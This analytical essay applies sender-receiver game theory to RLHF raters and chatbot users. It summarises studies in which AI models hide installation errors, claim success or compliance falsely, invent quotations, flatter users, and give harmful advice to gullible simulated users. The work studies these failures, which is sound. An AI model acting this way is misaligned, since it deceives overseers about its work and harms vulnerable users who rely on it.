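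If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). A one-point lead gives a 73% chance. Anything raters reliably favour therefore raises the score, including the appearance of accuracy. *The Polite Liar* argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, and that they often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to a hedged one that is right. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and co-authors found raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training models to satisfy those preferences sometimes made them less truthful.

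### The rater as receiver

In the lying models' terms, the AI model is the sender and the rater is the receiver. The state is the answer's actual quality, for example whether a program works. The message is the answer, including any claims about its quality, and the receiver's action is the rating. The bias is the gap between what raters approve of and what is true.

This bias shrinks as the answer gets better, unlike the share analyst's constant b. A rater does best to give each answer the rating it deserves, but training pushes towards the highest rating whatever the answer is worth, so the bias is largest for the worst answer and zero for a perfect one. The model is in the same position as the job applicant whose claims gave employers no information, but ratings can still be informative because raters can check some of what they read.

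The sender-receiver model fits AI training imperfectly. An analyst exaggerates because of what she believes about investors, but an AI model can come to exaggerate without any beliefs about raters, because training makes the kinds of answers that scored well more frequent. A false claim that arises this way may not be a lie, but it can still deceive, much as the *Photuris* firefly's flash does.

During the last stage of training, the receiver is the reward model, which does not change. It resembles the partly naive receivers of Kartik and his co-authors, who discount messages by a fixed amount that the sender can offset. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), one language model likewise learns by reinforcement to persuade another whose parameters stay fixed. In *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), a theoretical study of cheap talk between learning algorithms, the receiver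 instead learns faster than the sender, which constrains the sender enough for an informative language to emerge. Developers can move towards that case by collecting fresh ratings between rounds of training, but within a round only the sender learns.

Raters also seldom suffer from their mistakes. Unlike an investor who loses money by believing a bad tip, a rater who approves a faulty program usually gets the same pay and never learns of the fault.

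### When a false claim of success pays

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on checking. Suppose that a model has failed at a task. If it claims success and the rater believes it, it earns 1. If the rater catches the false claim, it earns −0.5. If it admits failure, it earns 0.4. When raters check a share c of claims, and every check reveals the truth, a false claim earns on average

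(1 − c) − 0.5c = 1 − 1.5c

This exceeds 0.4 whenever c is below 0.4, so training favours false claims if raters check fewer than 40% of them and admissions if raters check more. The analyst's exaggeration changed gradually with the share of naive investors, but here a small change in checking near 40% reverses which one training favours.

If admitting failure earns h and a caught falsehood is penalized by f, the threshold is (1 − h)/(1 + f). Raising h from 0.4 to 0.7 cuts it from 40% to 20%, and so does raising f from 0.5 to 2. Imperfect checks increase the threshold. At the original payoffs, raters must check 80% of claims if a check exposes only half of the false ones, and no amount of checking is enough if it exposes fewer than 40%.

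Distrust without checking does much less, because it lowers the scores of true and false claims alike. Suppose raters take 0.3 off every claim of success. A false claim then scores 0.7, which is still higher than the score for admitting failure. If they take off 0.7, a false claim scores only 0.3, but so does a true one, and a model that had done the work would score higher by saying that it had failed.

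### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what a model did. In one example, an assistant has two software packages to install, and the rater sees only the log. The second installation may fail, and the assistant can suppress any error message by adding a short instruction to its command. A log with nothing about the second package can therefore mean that the assistant hid a failure or that it never tried to install the package.

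The rater has a fixed belief about what a silent log means and rates the log by its expected value under that belief, so he isn't naive in the strict sense. The table shows the case in which he thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or didn't try.

| What the assistant does | True value | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Installs both packages | 11 | 11 |
| Installs the first, fails at the second, shows the error | −4 | −4 |
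| Installs the first, fails at the second, hides the error | −5 | −2 |
| Installs the first and stops | 1 | −2 |

Hiding the error makes the outcome worse by 1 but raises the rater's estimate by 2. If the second installation succeeds half the time, an assistant that hides its failures is worth 3 on average, but raters estimate its worth at 4.5. An assistant that shows its failures is worth 3.5, and raters estimate this correctly, so RLHF selects the assistant that hides them.

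In general, if s is the rater's suspicion that a silent log hides a failure and d is the extra harm of hiding it, he values a silent log at 1 − s(5 + d). Hiding pays when this is above −4, which means

s < 5/(5 + d)

With d = 1, hiding a failure is the better strategy until the rater is 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. If hiding did no extra harm, it would be better unless the rater were certain, because even a slight chance that nothing went wrong makes silence look better than an error message.

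Lang and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive inflation and define it by comparing the model's policy (its way of choosing actions) with the truly best policy. The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which the rater's estimate exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its average estimated value are both higher than the best policy's. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive or a literally false statement.

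Raters can also be too suspicious. Suppose the second installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after the first package. If the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, he values a silent log at −4.4. Trying openly is worth −2.5, so RLHF teaches the assistant to try, although stopping is truly worth 1. Lang and colleagues call this fault overjustification: the policy reduces the rater's underestimation but lowers the true value. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next week's. They prove that, when the state fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that is optimal according to the raters' evaluations but not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

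A rater who knew the policy would avoid both errors. If he knew that the assistant always attempts the second package and hides its failures, he would read silence as failure and value it at −5, so hiding failures would no longer improve the assistant's rating. Lang and colleagues show that for an ideal reasoner who knows the policy, the estimated value equals the true value on average. Such a reasoner is the strategic receiver of the standard theory, and they consider this case unrealistic. A rater's knowledge of the policy would also go out of date as training changed the policy.

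### Raters who run out of time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested real raters. They trained one model of seven billion parameters, small even then, to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and another to write programs. For each question, the model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. Thirty-five experienced readers hired online judged the answers, with three minutes for each question, and ten students of computing or electronics judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Wen and colleagues drew 250 questions for each task and compared the raters' verdicts with the known answers, for outputs from before and after RLHF.

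Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the questions, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and one to general preferences from a public website that compares chatbots. They had too few ratings to fit a reward model for the programs. Raters in a pilot had mostly run a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
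|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points with the general reward model. With the specific reward model, raters were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin, so, like the receivers in Cai and Wang's game, they would have done better to ignore the sender.

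The raters who judged programs could write and run their own tests. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, yet they accepted more faulty programs. The trained model's programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, which made them hard to read, and the faulty ones often passed every test a rater wrote. When answering questions, the trained model invented quotations and statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

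These results undermine the idea of a fixed naive share, because training can lower the detection rate that was supposed to restrain it. The effect did not depend on a few gullible people. The share of raters who became less accurate ranged from 71% on the questions with the specific reward model to 90% on the programs. In the setting with the specific reward model, raters rejected 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% afterwards. With the invented payoffs above, that drop would have taken them below the 40% threshold.

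In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question how far the study reflects ordinary RLHF. They re-examined its code and found that the reward models for the questions never saw the passage, and that the answering model saw such a short extract that at least 86% of the questions were unanswerable from it. The sender did not know the state and the receiver could not check it, so training could reward little except persuasive argument. When the researchers re-ran the training with the general reward model and gave both sides the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

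That run also used a newer model and had it reason step by step. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model did not learn to answer correctly, but perhaps not all of the original result. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They found milder cuts in the programming task, where the model received incomplete descriptions of about a third of the problems. They accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment measures how strongly that incentive operates in ordinary RLHF.

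Their critique does not overturn the finding that human raters accepted more wrong answers after training. The sensible reading is that RLHF teaches a model to mislead when it can't find the truth or the raters can't check it, and that it may teach accuracy when the model and the raters both have the information they need.

### What later work adds

Newer models carry out long tasks with software tools, and raters who read only the final answer see little of the work. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, to follow a given procedure, such as opening fifty files one at a time. Under default conditions, none of them did so in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure all ten times and then took a shortcut each time. Nine raters who read only the text failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied.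 Simple credulity does not explain this failure, because the raters did not recognise honest reports either.

Shin argues that the gap is inevitable when the reward depends on text alone and that nobody can detect it from text. The second claim is true almost by definition if the model writes the same words whether or not it follows the procedure. The first claim needs caution, because it comes from a single author's preprint and the behaviour varied greatly with the task. Compliance was 97% when the model was told to keep an audit trail, and it rose from 0% to 75% when Shin removed the tools that allowed the shortcut.

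Other results suggest that training on ratings does not make models less honest in general. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that includes RLHF. Tuned models deceived less in cooperative conversations, by as much as 70% in one about nutrition and 24% in one about charity. They often deceived more in strategic tasks, such as a negotiation game. Sender-receiver theory would predict this difference, because the sender's bias is small when both sides want the same outcome.

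*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Further training towards consistent answers raised sycophancy by 19.8% in a version of Llama 3.1 without RLHF, but changed it by only −0.2% in the version with RLHF. The earlier training on ratings seems to have protected the model. The comparison covers one small model, and it tests how well honesty survives later training, not whether RLHF made the model honest.

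Developers' own reports on their newest models are also mixed. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third party's summary of the system card (the developer's safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the best results of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, reads that model's card as showing honesty "improved quite a bit across the board", especially in work with tools. But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made up factual claims slightly more often. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an unsigned digest of another Anthropic card, Mythos 5 sometimes presented guesses as facts in sessions with staff and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort.

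These cards do not separate the effect of human ratings from that of the rest of training, so they can't show whether RLHF helped or hurt. They do show that models can become more honest as they become more capable. The remaining faults tend to be hard for a reader to notice, because they are in the confidence of an answer or in a step that nobody watched.

### Are AI raters less credulous?

Developers increasingly use AI models as raters because they are cheap and don't get tired. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) compared people and AI models on a related weakness. Fifty people chose the better of two AI answers and then had to justify their choice, but on some trials the screen showed them the answer they had rejected. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of these trials, and some praised the rejected answer in detail.

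Wu then had fifteen AI models each choose an answer and explain why, and told them they had preferred the other one. Nine models corrected this false claim almost every time, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu instead described their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. Some models relied on seeing their earlier explanation to catch the false claim. Without it, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim in 52% of cases, up from 1.5%.

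AI raters are thus better than people at noticing a swap, at least while their own notes are in view, but most of them yield to pressure. Those two tests don't measure whether a rater believes a false claim about the work, but Shin's test does. In it, AI auditors who read only the text did better than the human raters but still poorly, recognising 40% of the compliant sessions while the humans recognised none. The AI raters in both studies are older than the best current models.

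A further risk of using one AI model for every rating is that a phrase that fools it once will probably fool it every time, and training will find that phrase. Human raters differ, so an answer gets a high average score from them only if it persuades many kinds of reader.

Errors by either kind of rater can be hard to detect afterwards. Wu deliberately reversed some of the preference labels used to train reward models. Reversing 10% of them lowered the usual accuracy measure by only 0.9 points, and halving the strength of the reward signal required reversing between a sixth and a third, depending on the model. Errors on close calls, where a persuasive answer is most likely to tip a rater, did far more harm than errors on easy pairs. When half the labels were wrong, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than choosing at random, yet the reward model's own scores kept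 rising. Wu judged the answers with a reward model trained on the uncorrupted labels, so the test shows how errors spread but not how good the original labels were.

### What each remedy changes

Remedies can lower the share of false claims that raters believe, reduce the bias, or raise the penalty for detected falsehoods.

| Remedy | Quantity it changes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| More time, tools or complete records for raters | Share believed | Cost, and models can learn to pass simple checks |
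| Fresh ratings and a new reward model | Share believed | Raters must first see through the new trick |
| Scoring against known answers | Bias | Many tasks have no known answer |
| More reward for admitting failure | Bias | Too much makes giving up pay |
| Heavier penalty for caught falsehoods | Penalty | Works only on falsehoods that somebody catches |
| Correcting scores for what raters could not see | Bias | Requires a model of raters' beliefs |

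Scoring against known answers is the best-supported remedy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead of approval, its correctness improved, and its remaining errors misled raters far less often. The change removes the source of the bias, because a persuasive wrong answer no longer earns a reward. It suits mathematics and programs with thorough tests, but it helps little with advice or long reports, which have no answer key.

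Giving raters more time and tools for the same kind of checking may not be enough if training has already adapted to it. The programming raters in the same study had ten minutes and could run code, but still accepted nearly half of the faulty programs. Shin proposes auditing the record of the model's tool use. The software that runs the tools writes that record, so the model can't improve it with better wording. A heavier penalty complements such audits but has no effect on claims that no audit reaches. It works like the lying costs in Kartik's models, except that the AI model is penalized only when caught.

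Lang and colleagues tried the last remedy in the table. They gave the learning algorithm a correct account of what their simulated rater believed on seeing each log. It found the best policy in three of four test cases, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none. In the fourth case, the learned policy still hid errors. The algorithm could not infer from the rater's choices how much he minded hidden errors, because some runs with and without the hiding instruction looked the same to him. When the choices leave no such ambiguity, small mistakes in the assumed beliefs do little damage, but describing what real raters believe about a long task is much harder than describing what a simulated rater believes.

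They also suggest mixing a few expensive ratings, made with full information, with many cheap ones, and letting raters question the model about what it did. Questioning would help raters catch a larger share of false claims only if the answers were reliable, and nobody yet has a dependable way to get a model to report everything it has information about. Until someone does, a rater who questions the model is still a receiver who can't check the message.

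## Users of AI systems as receivers

Users have a better reason than paid raters to catch an AI model's mistakes, because they act on its answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tax rule wants the truth and suffers if the answer is wrong. But users often have trouble spotting mistakes, because they tend to ask about things they don't already know. When the receiver is a user, the state is the fact he is asking about rather than the quality of the answer.

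### An adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an AI adviser keeps misleading them. In the first three of its four experiments, American students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with the language model GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. Over the first four conversations it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the student. The instructions warned students that the adviser might not always be correct.

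The table shows how often students switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. In the first two rows, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. In the last two, it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was arguing for a falsehood.

| Fifth question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
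|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Student sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers trusted a bad adviser less. Students who didn't learn them showed no clear difference in trust between the two advisers, as the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Even with feedback, 61% of unsure students followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

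The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using adults recruited online. In the first conversation, before either adviser had a record, people who disagreed with the AI model switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. The rate of switching to the AI model's answer was 90% after it had given four right answers and 55% after two right and two wrong. People seem to trust an AI adviser a great deal at first and to trust it less when they learn of its errors.

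Users can sometimes tell a true answer from a false one without help. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people who were 90% confident in their own answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true correction than a false one. For people who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. Participants were rarely very confident in their answers, and users who already felt sure would have less reason to ask a chatbot.

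Noticing a falsehood also did little to change how people saw the adviser. When the adviser contradicted them in the first four conversations, students without feedback in the third experiment accepted 81% of the true answers but only 48% of the false ones. Yet the students who had heard four falsehoods, and resisted many of them, were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

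The experiments probably overstate how easily AI models mislead people in ordinary use, because students earned nothing for being right and the researchers had instructed the adviser to argue for falsehoods. Studies with other tasks also find that users miss errors. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted plausible false statements in a chatbot's answers while people solved a quiz, summarised an article or planned a trip, with a search engine open on the same screen. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of such research, the experiment had 77 participants. Those who relied most on the chatbot copied whole paragraphs, skipped the step of understanding the task, and accepted false statements even after hesitating over them.

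Training in AI use does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. Physicians who received advice with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct advice. In a University of Oxford study, members of the public who asked language models for medical advice often got a mix of good and bad information and struggled to tell the two apart.

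### Warnings and distrust

Chatbots commonly carry a warning that they can make mistakes. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested one in a randomised trial of 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three cases that the researchers had written to fit two diagnoses equally well, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

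Sender-receiver theory gives a reason to expect little from a general warning that a chatbot can make mistakes. Like a babbling sender's message, the warning is the same whether the answer is true or false, so it doesn't help the user judge a particular answer. It could still remind users of something they had forgotten, but most users have probably heard that chatbots make mistakes.

A chatbot that expressed doubt only when it was likely to be wrong would give users a useful signal. Training can discourage this if raters mark down hedged answers, as *The Polite Liar* argues they do. Users may also not know how to respond to signs that an answer may be wrong, and doubt helps them only if they can find the right one. In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants were less confident in their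 final answers when an assistant's explanation was inconsistent, but those answers were no more accurate.

The medical students were far from credulous. On average they gave the AI model's advice a weight of 0.15, where 0 means ignoring advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The average in earlier studies, most of them about human advisers, was 0.30. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that the students underweighted the advice, and suggest that their trust was already so low that a warning could hardly reduce it. But the cases had no clearly right diagnosis, so the trial shows only that the students gave AI advice less weight than people usually give advice, not that they gave it too little.

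Users can distrust correct answers. In the experiment with the inconsistent assistant, participants were less confident, asked more follow-up questions and took longer when the assistant was right than when it was wrong. The right answers may have been the counterintuitive ones, so that participants' own mistaken hunches made them doubt those answers. Jones and colleagues also cite research from before chatbots which found that people trusted computers too little in some circumstances and too much in others.

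Medical students switched 15% of the time and undergraduates 89%, but under different conditions. The medical students were working in their own field and read a fixed explanation, while the undergraduates were unsure of their answers and argued with an adviser that replied to their objections. On a question where students were confident, Jones and colleagues found that 42% switched after a conversation, compared with 17% when one line naming the supposedly correct answer replaced the conversation.

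### Users who reward flattery

Users of AI models sometimes prefer distorted messages, whereas the investors who believed Blodget's ratings would have preferred accurate ones. If developers train a model on users' reactions, the users' preference becomes part of the model's bias as a sender.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

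OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not work out how much each change contributed.

The problem got through testing because the tests relied partly on the same receivers. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' judgement. It has since said it will block a release over such concerns even when users react favourably.

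In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured what users like about such models and how it affects them. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of disputes in which readers of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong.

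In the main experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Both groups called the model "objective" and "fair" about equally often.

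Both versions took sides, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have rated a neutral adviser. Part of the difference in ratings may come from people disliking the version that criticised them. But training on ratings favours the higher-rated version whether people liked it or disliked the other one.

An invented example shows how users' preferences create a bias. Suppose that a user shows a chatbot an essay of quality x, the chatbot says that its quality is m, and the user rates the reply at

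sm − w(m − x)²

Let s be how much the user enjoys praise and w how heavily they mark down a misleading reply. Training that maximises the user's rating leads the chatbot to report the essay's quality as m = x + s/(2w), where x is its true quality. With s = 1 and w = 1, the chatbot overstates the quality by 0.5. If the user notices less of the error, so that w falls to 0.25, it overstates the quality by 2. The formula has the same form as Kartik's result for lying costs, with the user's ability to notice exaggeration in place of the penalty for lying. Flattery should therefore be worst on questions where users can't check the answer, such as who was right in a quarrel.

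The user in this example need not be credulous. He could discount the flattery, judge his essay accurately and still rate the flattering reply higher. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment didn't discount the flattery enough, since they came away more convinced that they had been right.

Flattery may also make other claims more persuasive. Jones and colleagues found that when the adviser flattered the student in its first message, the odds that the student would adopt its answer were about two and a half times as high. No other feature of the opening message predicted success. This is a correlation, and the advisers may have flattered students who were already easier to persuade. Newer models may flatter less. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered the student in 8% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40%.

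### Treating susceptible users differently

A chatbot that talks to users separately can treat each one differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when developers train a model on users' approval and some users approve of harmful answers. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to behave safely. Other AI models played the users and gave a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the model on this feedback.

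At first, every simulated user gave feedback that a model could exploit. A travel assistant learned to respond to failures of its booking tool by saying that the booking had succeeded, or by persuading the user not to make the trip. A model acting as a therapist learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapist's users exploitable. The background notes for these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the notes for the others suggested independence. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave the rest appropriate advice. Even when the notes didn't mention gullibility, it distinguished the two groups by picking up other differences. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training.

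Remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, reduced the harm only slightly but improved the test scores. When another AI model filtered out harmful conversations, the travel assistant stopped lying about bookings and talked users out of booking instead. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, and all the users were simulated, so the study shows that training can produce such targeting but not how often it happens in products. Paid raters are safer in this respect, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual rater and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

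In the models of Kartik and his co-authors, targeting has almost the opposite effect. A sender who can recognise naive receivers inflates messages to them by only b instead of b/α, and sends strategic receivers the interval messages of the standard game.

The earlier example of the hotel reviewer shows who gains. She has a bias of half a point on a ten-point scale, and half of her readers are naive. The second column assumes that she can write to each kind of reader separately and that the strategic readers know this.

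| | One score for all readers | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a naive reader | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Loss of a strategic reader | 0.014 | 1.59 |
| Loss averaged over all readers | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Reviewer's loss | 0.25 | 0.92 |

Naive readers gain because the reviewer no longer exaggerates to offset other readers' discounting of her scores. Strategic readers lose nearly all the detail they had. The reviewer also does worse. She would be better off not knowing which readers are naive, but once she knows, she can't convince strategic readers that she will ignore it. If naive readers are very rare, their loss falls from about 33 to 0.24, while strategic readers are barely affected because they were already getting little more than intervals.

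Williams and colleagues' gullible users did badly because the chatbot could tell them apart from other users, whose ratings would otherwise have protected them. Suppose that a harmful but agreeable answer gets a rating of 1 from gullible users and 0 from everyone else, while good advice gets 0.2 and 0.8. If the chatbot must give everyone the same answer, the agreeable one gets a higher average rating only when over half of users are gullible. With 2% gullible, training favours good advice for all. If the chatbot can tell users apart, giving gullible users the harmful answer raises its average rating from 0.788 to 0.804, and training favours even this small gain.

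Whether susceptible people are hurt when a sender targets them therefore depends on how the other receivers affect the sender's behaviour. Investors who discount an analyst's figures lead her to exaggerate more, so naive investors are better off if she addresses them separately. Users who punish bad advice give a chatbot reason to avoid it with everyone, but once the chatbot can recognise the users who don't punish it, it no longer has that reason with them. Training on users' approval resembles the second case.

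A chatbot that remembers past conversations has more information for telling users apart. OpenAI noted that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did. A long record might also reveal differences in how easily users are persuaded. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people who claimed expertise in a subject were no harder to persuade about it than others.

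### Are more persuasive messages less accurate?

Developers or their customers may also train models to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured how far conversations with AI models moved people's political opinions under different training methods and instructions. It estimates that a model using the most persuasive combination would shift opinions by 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 on average. Such a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation.

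The more persuasive versions also made more inaccurate claims. This could mean that falsehoods persuade, or that whatever makes a model more persuasive also makes it less accurate. To test this, the researchers told one model to use made-up information. It made more inaccurate claims than a model told only to use information, but it wasn't significantly more persuasive, which favours the second explanation.

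*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much it changed people's views better than the number of accurate claims did. AI models write faster than people and can fit in more claims, which may account for much of their advantage. Human persuaders who made more claims also changed people's views more.

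If receivers respond to the number of claims and rarely check them, a sender gains by adding true claims until she runs out, and then by adding doubtful ones. A penalty aimed at deliberate lies would miss much of the resulting error. These studies show that inaccurate claims don't reduce persuasion, but they don't measure how far people end up from the truth, because they concern political opinions, where there may be no correct answer.

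Jones and colleagues used questions that had correct answers. In their fourth experiment, human advisers won people over 65% of the time when defending the truth and 33% when defending a falsehood. GPT-5 won them over 78% and 63% of the time. Defending the truth seems to help AI models less than it helps people, although the experiment was too small to establish the difference. A fluent sender may be able to make either answer sound reasonable.

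### What kind of receiver is a user?

Some users are almost strictly naive when they know little about a question, but users in general are not. Only 17% of confident students changed their answer because an AI model gave a different one, and medical students mostly kept their own diagnoses.

The evidence that users take a few steps of reasoning about the sender's motives is weaker still. Students who had just learned that their adviser was wrong every time were as likely to blame honest error as an instruction to mislead them, and people whom a chatbot had flattered described it as objective. Users seldom seem to consider that an AI model's answer might be biased, perhaps because they can't picture what the model stands to gain, as they can with an analyst or a salesman.

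The results on factual questions best fit a coarse average discount, in which users have a rough idea of how reliable AI models are and apply it to each one they meet. That would explain why trust is high in the first conversation, why a general warning adds little, and why students without feedback trusted the adviser that had always been wrong as much as the one that had always been right. It would also explain why feedback matters, since it lets users judge an adviser on its own record.

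Trusting an adviser on this basis can be sensible. When participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments were at least 90% confident, 45% of their answers were wrong. A confident participant would therefore have done better by deferring to any adviser that was right more than 55% of the time, as an ordinary chatbot may well be on such questions. A fully rational person with no feedback might behave similarly. Feedback separates the two accounts better. A fully strategic receiver who had seen an adviser choose the wrong one of two answers four times in a row would be inclined to pick the other answer, but most unsure students still followed the adviser.

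The fit is imperfect because users who know something about the subject judge an answer by its content as well as its source. Jehiel's theory also requires people's general expectations to match the facts, and none of these studies measured whether users' trust matches how often chatbots are right in everyday use.

If users do judge a chatbot on every topic by its average accuracy, the most dangerous chatbot is one that is accurate about most things and biased about a few. Someone who has had years of good answers about history and cooking has no particular reason to discount its advice on which insurance to buy. He may not find out for a long time that the policy was poor, and even then he may not connect it with the chatbot.
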